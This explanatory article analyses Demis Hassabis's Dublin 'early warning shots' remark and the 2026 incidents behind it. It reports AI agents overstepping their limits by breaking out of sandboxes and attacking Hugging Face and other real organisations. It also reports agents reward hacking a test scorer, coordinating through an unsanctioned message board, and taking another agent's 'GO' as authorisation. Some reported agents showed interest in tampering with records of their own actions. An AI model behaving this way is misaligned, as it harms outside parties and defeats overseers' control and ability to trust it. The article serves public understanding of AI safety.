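# Demis Hassabis's "early warning shots" remark in Dublin, October 2026, and the debate over whether small AI incidents prompt action

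## What did Hassabis say in Dublin?

On 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the artificial intelligence laboratory Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin that recent hacking incidents by AI agents were "early warning shots". An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction. Earlier in 2026, agents from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In the best known case, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models.

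A warning shot is a shot fired to alert rather than to hit. By extension, it is a small harmful event that people take as a warning of a larger one. Researchers who study the dangers of AI have long used the phrase. They disagree about whether small failures will come before a catastrophic one, and whether anyone would recognise them and act. Hassabis had used the phrase in public since at least May 2026. News outlets reported the Dublin remark in languages including English, Spanish, Chinese, Ukrainian, Serbian and Persian, and their versions differ, mainly on how soon worse incidents could come.

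### The summit

Ireland held the International AI Summit at the Royal Dublin Society during its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's event page, *International AI Summit*, lists the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as organiser and gives the theme as "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". Delegates attended by invitation only. Safety was a small part of the plan. The three main themes were applied AI, infrastructure and "The AI Opportunity Ahead", and the Government of Ireland's summit site, *International AI Summit*, lists "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage" among the strands running across them.

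Carolan (2026) reported in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that at least three European Commissioners and four Irish ministers were due to attend, and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026), her dispatch from the day, describes a trade showcase where executives dominated the agenda while protesters outside criticised the lack of independent or critical voices. Hassabis therefore gave his warning at an event that its hosts had designed to promote AI, to an audience that included some of the officials who regulate it.

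Hassabis made the "early warning shots" remark at the October event in Dublin. That event is easy to confuse with the 13 November meeting there, where EU heads of government discussed AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

### The quotation, claim by claim

The Irish presidency streamed the October summit on YouTube, but the quotations in circulation come from news reports, many of them based on Reuters or AFP coverage. The fullest English text appears in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). Matching translations, both credited to Reuters, appear in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google DeepMind執行長警告 AI 駭客攻擊是「早期警訊」籲速推國際監管* (2026) and the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

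In the English version, Hassabis called the incidents "early warning shots for us". He said they "aren't that major" because "systems aren't that powerful yet", but that unless "we" did more work on "securing these systems", such incidents could become major over "next year and the next couple years". By "we" he meant the industry, individual companies and governments.

Those two sentences hold four separate claims, and each needs a little care.

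Hassabis described the incidents as warnings. The words "hacking incidents" are in brackets in the English text, so a reporter added them, but they seem accurate. In *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) quotes him referring to this year's hacking attacks by AI agents. AFP described the subject more broadly. In its Spanish story, which the Costa Rican site CR Hoy reprinted as *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026), he was speaking of cases in which developers had lost control of autonomous agents. He called these warning signs "en cierto modo", or "in a way", a qualification missing from the Reuters wording.

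Loss of control, the concept AFP used, is a situation in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they do not promptly stop it. The European Commission counts it among the "systemic risks" that its AI rules address, SBS News reported when new parts of those rules took effect in August 2026. It differs from misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A misaligned model is still under control if its operators keep it contained. Hassabis described misalignment while he was still chief executive, when he told Bloomberg Television that more autonomous systems carry more risk of "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. In Dublin he asked for work on "securing these systems", which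 most naturally means containment and protection. In the quoted sentences, he does not discuss whether developers can give a model the right goals in the first place.

His second claim was that the incidents stayed small because today's systems are weak. According to 刘, he contrasted this with a change in the industry, which he thought had entered an era of agents over the past year. A system that can act by itself can finish more real tasks, which makes it both more useful and riskier. If he is right, existing safeguards did little to keep the outcomes mild, and a similar lapse with a stronger model would do more damage. However, weakness cannot be the whole explanation. In a case that Anthropic disclosed four days before the summit, one of its Claude models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police through a web form, and 刘 notes that an ordinary safeguard, the police site's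 spam filter, stopped it.

The third claim is only that incidents could become major. In the quoted words, Hassabis gave no probability and did not describe what a major incident would look like. The claim also depends on the fourth claim, the condition about more work. The headline in The News International, which includes the phrase "just the beginning", omits that condition and turns a conditional warning into a forecast.

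### "One or two years"

The reports differ most on timing. *Laboratorija za istraživanje VI* (2026) carried another version in Serbia, by way of the French newspaper *Le Figaro*. The News International ran a second article a day after its first, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The table compares the versions, with the foreign ones in translation.

| Report | When larger incidents could come | How the report presents it |
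|---|---|---|
| The News International, 14 October | "next year and the next couple years" | Direct quotation |
| 刘 | next year or the coming years | Paraphrase |
| InternetUA | as early as next year or in the next few years | Paraphrase, then again inside quotation marks |
| 商傳媒 | one to two years; further down, next year or the coming years | Paraphrase |
| CR Hoy, from AFP | one or two years | Paraphrase |
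| The News International, 15 October | a year or two | Paraphrase |
| *Laboratorija za istraživanje VI* | one to two years | Direct quotation, in Serbian |

"One or two years" looks like a news agency's summary that became more definite as other outlets repeated it. AFP put only the words "serious incidents" in quotation marks, but the Serbian report presents the whole sentence, including the time span, as something Hassabis said. Some outlets gave only one end of the range. Correo's *Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían causar incidentes graves* (2026), from Peru, put "in two years" in its headline, while Radio Farda's *مدیران گوگل و مایکروسافت هم درباره خطرات فزاینده هوش مصنوعی هشدار دادند* reported in Persian that far more serious incidents might come from next year.

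He may still have used both wordings at different times that day. But the English quotation is the one to use for his own words, and its meaning is looser than the paraphrase. "Next year" was less than three months off when he spoke. "The next couple years" has no firm end, and in ordinary speech might run to 2028 or a little beyond. The paraphrase is a fair summary of the length of time, but it suggests a deadline, whereas he described a period over which the danger grows unless people act.

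InternetUA made the tone more alarming as well as changing the timing. In its second quotation, Hassabis says the situation could change fast and become "critical", whereas the English version refers only to incidents that could be "major".

The following week, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years. Earlier in 2026 his estimate had been three to five years, according to the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). If limited capability has kept incidents small, as he argued in Dublin, then AGI arriving sooner means less time in which they stay small, though he does not appear to have drawn that connection himself.

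### The remedies he named

Hassabis proposed that new models should "probably" be tested first in sandboxes with no network connection, according to AFP's account in CR Hoy. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a model under test from affecting anything outside it. The proposal rather directly addresses the year's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and Anthropic's models reached the internet from a third party's test environment, as 刘 reports. An agent with no connection would have no such controls to get past. However, a developer who tests an agent offline learns little about how it behaves on the live web, where many customers will use it. The word "first" suggests that Hassabis had connected tests in mind for a later stage, though AFP does not say so.

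He also wanted the industry to borrow from older fields that handle dangerous things. According to The News International, he said there was a lot of work to do in "cross-pollinating" ideas from biology and the nuclear sector. The Irish Times used the nuclear comparison in its headline, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). The News International does not report which practices he meant, and the two fields have many, so the remark is better read as a direction of work than as a plan.

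Hassabis was more specific about oversight, proposing to "build up dynamically this kind of certification process", as The News International quotes him. Certification usually means that an examiner checks a product against a standard. Under his proposal, the requirements would be "proportionate with the risks as we see it", and regulators could revise them quickly as AI develops, which is hard to do with requirements fixed in a statute. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say who would examine the models or whether a lab could release one without a certificate. He also doesn't say who "we" are, which matters a good deal if he means the labs.

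Finally, Hassabis said he thought the world would *eventually* need an international body. InternetUA and 刘 describe it as a standards body. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that he had already proposed the idea in July. In Dublin he added that the body would have to be agile enough to leave room for innovation. InternetUA also notes that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for restrictions of this kind.

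商傳媒 reports that Hassabis sees an urgent need for new AI safety laws, but that call probably came from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who spoke at the same summit. Both articles in The News International, as well as 刘 and InternetUA, attribute the call for safety legislation that keeps pace with innovation to Smith. A week later, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that rushing to legislate before people understand the technology almost inevitably produces the wrong regulation, which is worse than none, as 澎湃新闻 reported. That view is compatible with adaptive certification and an eventual international body, but harder to reconcile with an urgent demand for new laws.

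### His position at Google

Several of these reports also get his job wrong. 商傳媒 calls him chief executive of Google DeepMind, and 刘's headline calls him chief scientist of Google. He had given up the first post on 5 August 2026, when he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Jeff Dean held the second post and announced his departure the same day. Nolan (2026) describes the new arrangement in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. He oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

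Nolan described the change as formalising Hassabis's move away from day-to-day management and towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Jungco (2026), in *Google Reshuffles AI Leadership as Jeff Dean Leaves*, called it a move into a research role. Hassabis also told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

"Lab leader" is still a fair description of Hassabis, as a founder who chairs the lab and often speaks for it in public, but readers may wrongly take it to mean that he is in charge of building and testing the models. When he told the summit that "individual companies" had to do more, he was including Google, but he made no commitment on its behalf in his quoted remarks. A decision to test the next Gemini model offline would now fall first to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

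## Which incidents was he talking about, and were they minor?

Hassabis named no incident in his quoted remarks from Dublin, but since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute had each acknowledged that agents had acted against real organisations during tests. The Hugging Face incident was by far the largest, and whether the year's incidents "aren't that major" depends mostly on how serious one considers it.

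### The Hugging Face incident

Agents began leaving unsanctioned messages two months before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to 12 May, when the company was training several research models in sandboxes. One agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking for it in a shared internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. The service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned, and by 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet.

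People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the service in this way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI removed the access they had gained, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

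One of those evaluations was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. On 8 July agents working on it set up a new message board. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided up the work and agreed on signals for "hold" and "stop", and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

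On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined quickly.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, when OpenAI had still not noticed it. OpenAI's agents had by then returned to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July finally led to a broad investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

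### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and it is an old problem in machine learning. In OpenAI's example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Most cases in today's models are simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI found that more elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that the training then reinforced it.

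A second cause was the agents' persistence. Before the incident, there were 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some had no solution because the weakness that the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on reasoning were the most likely to find the board and use it.

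OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the automated scorer worked seemed to matter more than stealing answers. Within hours, agents had found a general way to produce the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained each flag, so they went looking for clues about the scorer, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and they could have cheated successfully days earlier.

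Goals also passed from agent to agent. OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that it should not do real harm to an outside party. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. But some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

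Finally, the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, because the aim was to measure their full ability. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates, in hindsight, that the system it had in late August for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already seen warnings in May and June and let the runs continue.

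The outside investigators describe several limits on their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, so the company is the only source for the first messages, in May, and for most of the later intrusion into its own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flag in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They gave much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which Wijk and colleagues call "often-unreliable". They also say that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls. The counts of agents and messages come fairly directly from a copy of the board,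 so they are probably more reliable than the findings about motive, which depend on interpreting what the agents wrote.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs turned up three break-ins, and in August the company found a fourth that its first search had missed. All four happened in test environments from an outside company, Irregular, during exercises in which a model must find a hidden flag. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

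| Model | What it did | Known harm | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry | 15 systems installed it within about an hour; the model then used a security firm's leaked credentials to get further in | Argued itself back to the view that everything was simulated |
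| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked a real target | Unauthorised access, which Anthropic provisionally rates no worse than the other cases | Had already tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work |

Anthropic's view of these incidents changed considerably between July and September. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had wrongly but perhaps reasonably believed they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from 9 September, withdraws most of that. The company now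 calls the incidents serious. It thinks its models were reckless in pursuit of the task and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

The change came mainly from experiments. Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the information they received. Clearer hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped in the original incident by luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its incident, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

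On 9 October, five days before Hassabis spoke, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a set of milder cases, including the false homicide tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account at length. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

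Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police in October, a delay the department called "unacceptable". In other cases, models ran commands on a university's server and queried a state agency's data without paying the required fee. Anthropic considers all of these much less severe than the four break-ins.

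The tip was not hacking in any sense, so it fits AFP's account of Hassabis's subject but not the Reuters one.

### Google and the British tests

Google's own Gemini model guessed login details and got into websites belonging to three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a September report in The Verge. Google says the model stopped each time, but the company disclosed the episode only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) dates the disclosure to August, based on a page from Irregular, which ran this test too. That page also carries a date in late September, so August may not be when the public learned of Gemini's part.

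Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind in May, so his "early warning shots for us" included one from his own company, although he doesn't mention it in any of his quoted remarks in Dublin.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a different kind of case, in which it had deliberately given models internet access. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs from a programme of 122 cybersecurity challenges. Most of those runs used Mythos 5 and the rest used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent created several fake identities to persuade human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic originally attributed its own incidents to a mistaken belief that the internet was out of reach. That cannot explain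 the Institute's runs, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's account.

### What the incidents have in common

Bouke, a computer scientist at Multimedia University in Malaysia, wanted a way to compare such reports with the tests researchers use to study agents. His audit covers 22 incident reports and 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026.

He treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task properly, with probability *s*; stop safely, with probability *g*; or cause an effect outside its approved limits, with probability *e*. Otherwise it tries again. If those probabilities stay constant and nobody intervenes, the chance that the agent eventually causes such an effect is *e*/(*s* + *g* + *e*).

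On an impossible task *s* is zero, so the risk depends heavily on whether the agent is willing to stop. Suppose it has a 1% chance of overstepping at each attempt and never gives up. The chance that it has overstepped is about 10% after ten attempts and over 99% after 500. If it also has a 9% chance of giving up at each attempt, the total risk never exceeds 10%. OpenAI says that agents at ExploitGym faced tasks with no solution and seldom quit. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task on the message board as one that some model had solved. In ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark that he cites, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a human instead.

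The model also splits *e* into two parts, the chance that an agent tries something forbidden and the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. The environment let the attempt succeed in 20 of the 22 incidents, and 19 involved a route to the internet from somewhere that was supposed to be closed. In 13 cases the agent carried on rather than stopping. Six involved tasks the agent could not complete within its limits, and in nine it is unclear from the reports whether it could have. Only one of the 22 happened in a product in ordinary use.

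These counts are bound to make environments look weak, because companies write incident reports after something has gone wrong and mostly don't record attempts that a sandbox blocked. The incidents also aren't fully independent, since at least six of them took place in test environments from Irregular. A second reader, who coded the reports without seeing the first set of answers, agreed with the first only 55% of the time on whether the task had been possible.

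A developer would have learned little from most of the 102 evaluations about whether a new model would quit an impossible task or break out of its sandbox. Of these, 87 recorded whether an agent broke its limits or the task's rules, but only 26 counted a safe stop as a distinct result, and only 20 did both. Most (79) did not distinguish agents that had failed from agents that had run out of attempts. None recorded everything that Bouke's model needs.

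### When an agent loses track of its limits

Audits of past incidents cannot easily separate one cause from another. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tried to do so by experiment. They built simulated office and engineering jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or restoring a database, each with a permitted way to finish. They then varied how urgent the job was, whether the agent could still see the rules about what it must not do, and whether a forbidden action was available.

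The second of these imitates something that happens in ordinary use. When an agent on a long job accumulates more text than it can hold, its software replaces the older text with a summary, which can easily leave out a prohibition. In one of the jobs, the agent was told to prepare to return a faulty system to an earlier version, then wait for a manager's approval. When the summary left out the approval requirement, the agent made the change without waiting.

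Five models completed 1,800 runs between them. An agent counted as out of control only if a forbidden action took effect, not if it merely considered one. The main experiment, with six kinds of job, gave these rates:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

Urgency made little difference overall. In ten more kinds of job, the violation rate was 62% when the rules were missing, the job was urgent and a forbidden action was available. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 92%. Restoring only the rules cut the overall rate to zero. Summaries that kept the rules were harmless, but in four of the most failure-prone jobs, summaries that omitted them led to violations 87% of the time.

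The result is strong but fairly narrow. An agent that breaks a rule it cannot see is not defying anyone, and the fault lies largely with the software around it. The zero also did not hold in the first experiment, where agents broke rules they could see about one time in eleven when they had the chance. And every job had a permitted solution, unlike many ExploitGym tasks.

Anthropic's incidents partly resemble this pattern. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in bounds, and Opus 4.7 behaved much better when given hints about authorisation. The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit, because reminding the agents that joined the attack of the rules would have told them nothing new. According to Wijk and colleagues, those agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

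### Was the damage small?

Hassabis has a good case that the incidents were minor, judged by the harm done. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its services. The agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. Anthropic's worst case exposed a few hundred database rows, while ordinary criminals regularly steal millions of records at a time. The false tip ended up in a spam folder.

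Both companies involved in the Hugging Face incident described it in stronger terms than Hassabis did. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident", Fortune (2026) reported, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it "an unprecedented event", as quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This does not really contradict Hassabis, because an incident can be the first of its kind and still do little damage.

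A better objection is that nobody can be sure of the total harm. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model had broken into their systems. In another case on Bouke's list, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not detect it until 11 August. The known harm is therefore a minimum, though large-scale damage would have been harder to miss.

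Hassabis's explanation for the small harm, that "systems aren't that powerful yet", holds up less well. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level control of part of its systems and could presumably have deleted or altered a great deal. The damage stayed small mainly because they happened to be looking for information about a scorer. Their activity dropped on 12 July because many of their runs had ended, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and because they had found little of use. More capable agents would make a future incident worse, as he says, but so would agents with today's capabilities and a different goal.

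### What did the behaviour show?

By this measure the Hugging Face incident was major. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves and attacked an outside company for days. Most joined in despite recognising that it was wrong. In at least a fifth of the transcripts the investigators studied, the agent showed an interest in tampering with the record of its own actions. As far as the investigators could tell, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" in August.

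The circumstances limit what can be concluded from it. Most of the activity came from one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model was being tested on its ability to attack software, and its usual safeguards were switched off. The agents were still trying to pass the test, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they wanted to escape or harm people. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no attempt to avoid oversight in its four cases.

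The two measures can rank incidents in opposite orders. Among its first three cases, Anthropic found the most serious impact in the Opus 4.7 attack, which exposed data. But the company is most concerned about Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to publish its package and kept finding reasons to believe that nothing was real. Gemini got into three companies' websites, but its conduct was among the more reassuring of the year, if Google's account is right. The false tip was minor on both measures, except that Anthropic took ten weeks to find it.

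Victims and the police naturally judge an incident by its harm, but the system's behaviour matters more as a warning about later systems. Developers can close a particular route to the internet far more easily than they can train out a tendency to keep going whatever the consequences. Anthropic's newer models still took the harmful course in about three in ten simulated runs.

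## Had he said it before, and what does he want done?

Hassabis had spoken of warning shots at least twice before Dublin, in May and July 2026, and meant something different each time. By October, other people had applied the phrase to the year's agent incidents.

### From what models can do to what agents did

In May he was talking about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had worried governments. It had caught businesses and officials unprepared, and he called that "probably a good warning shot across the bow", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In this sense, Mythos counted as a warning because a company had built it and institutions were not ready, whether or not it attacked anyone.

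In July he applied the phrase to AI-driven cyber risks in general, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The interview appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so he was almost certainly not referring to that incident. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he also released on 14 July, he described cybersecurity as a challenge that had already arrived and placed the problem of keeping control of increasingly independent systems "on the horizon".

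When Hassabis discussed agents with Axios in February 2025, he worried about what they could do "in the wrong hands". In Dublin he was talking about what agents had done by themselves, and the 2026 break-ins did not require a human wrongdoer.

This difference affects which remedies make sense. A developer can test a model for a dangerous ability before release and limit who may use it, but an agent that misbehaves may do damage during the test, before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

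He also gave a different forecast each time.

| When he spoke | What he called a warning shot | What he expected, and when |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Mythos catching governments and businesses unprepared | AGI around 2030, possibly 2029 |
| July 2026 | AI-driven cyber risks | Within 18 months, the same abilities and graver biological and nuclear threats could exist in open-source models that no government controls |
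| October 2026 | Hacking by AI agents | Incidents could become major "next year and the next couple years" |

These forecasts concern different events, so they are not one deadline that keeps moving. The 18 months he mentioned in July end in January 2028. AFP paraphrased his Dublin remark as "one or two years", wording that also appears in ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026). That range runs from October 2027 to October 2028. The two periods overlap, which suggests his view of when the danger would grow had stayed fairly steady.

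In the week after Dublin, his AGI forecast moved to 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). In May he had described the coming year of agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. The newer forecast leaves less time to learn from that practice.

### Who had already called the agent incidents a warning shot?

Fortune used the phrase in a headline on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The magazine wrote that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years, and that people had often dismissed the predictions as hypothetical or alarmist. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Common Dreams, called the incident "a quintessential warning shot". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told The Verge that it was "a pretty useful warning shot" because it showed both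 unintended consequences and how capable the models were.

Commentators drew different lessons from the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), published on 28 July, is about defending hospitals, utilities and banks, which could face more danger as capable models become widely available. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, is about loss of control. It describes the incident as the first known case in which a company's AI systems, out of its control, did things that would be a serious felony for a human. Its timeline ends in mid-September, a month before Dublin.

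OpenAI itself adopted the phrase on 26 August, calling the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world". It said the incident showed that capable agents without proper safeguards can already get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It added that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be able to do the same.

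Hassabis's "early warning shots for us" is close to OpenAI's wording, but he described current AI as less capable. He said that systems "aren't that powerful yet", while OpenAI said its models were now powerful enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. Both expect worse if nobody improves the safeguards, but they disagree on whether AI is already dangerously capable. The Hugging Face incident supports OpenAI's view.

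Hassabis had already used the warning-shot phrase before Dublin, and had already argued that limited trouble now should make people prepare for worse. He therefore only partly "adopted" the framing there, when he took up an established description of the agent incidents twelve weeks after Fortune's headline and seven weeks after OpenAI's report. The Dublin remark was new mainly because the chair of a competing lab was applying that description to the whole industry.

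### The July proposal

The "certification process" that Hassabis mentioned in Dublin looks like a short version of the plan in his July essay, which proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices American brokerage firms and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding, which would have to be enough to attract leading engineers and pay for computing power. He told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development.

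The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it was open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their own computers, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

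Labs would then share each new frontier model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model had dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It could test agents for attempts to bypass safety guardrails and for signs of deception. It would also check that a model produced reasoning that people can read.

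At first the body would consult the labs when designing these tests. Eventually it would write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. It would also replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months to begin with.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them would become compulsory for any frontier model sold in the United States. Hassabis wrote that this could happen quickly, but he gave no date and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the danger grew, the body could tighten its rules and even coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. The essay leaves open whether a lab could refuse to take part, though Semafor described the slowdown as potentially a mandated pause.

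Hassabis wanted the body to be operating by the end of 2026, and hoped that the American rules would lead to shared international ones. In February 2025 he had told Axios that rules for AI had "to be international", though he admitted that this was very hard to achieve. His later plan starts with American rules and seeks international agreement afterwards, which is probably more achievable but leaves other countries to accept rules they did not write.

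The proposal suits the dangers he described in May and July better than the incidents he described in October. A review before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The attack also began during a cybersecurity test, which is the kind of work the new body would do. The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar trouble in its own tests. In Dublin, Hassabis suggested that developers first test models without a network connection, which would address part of the problem. A requirement to report on powerful models that labs use only internally would address more of it, but he didn't propose one in the essay.

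### How people received the plan

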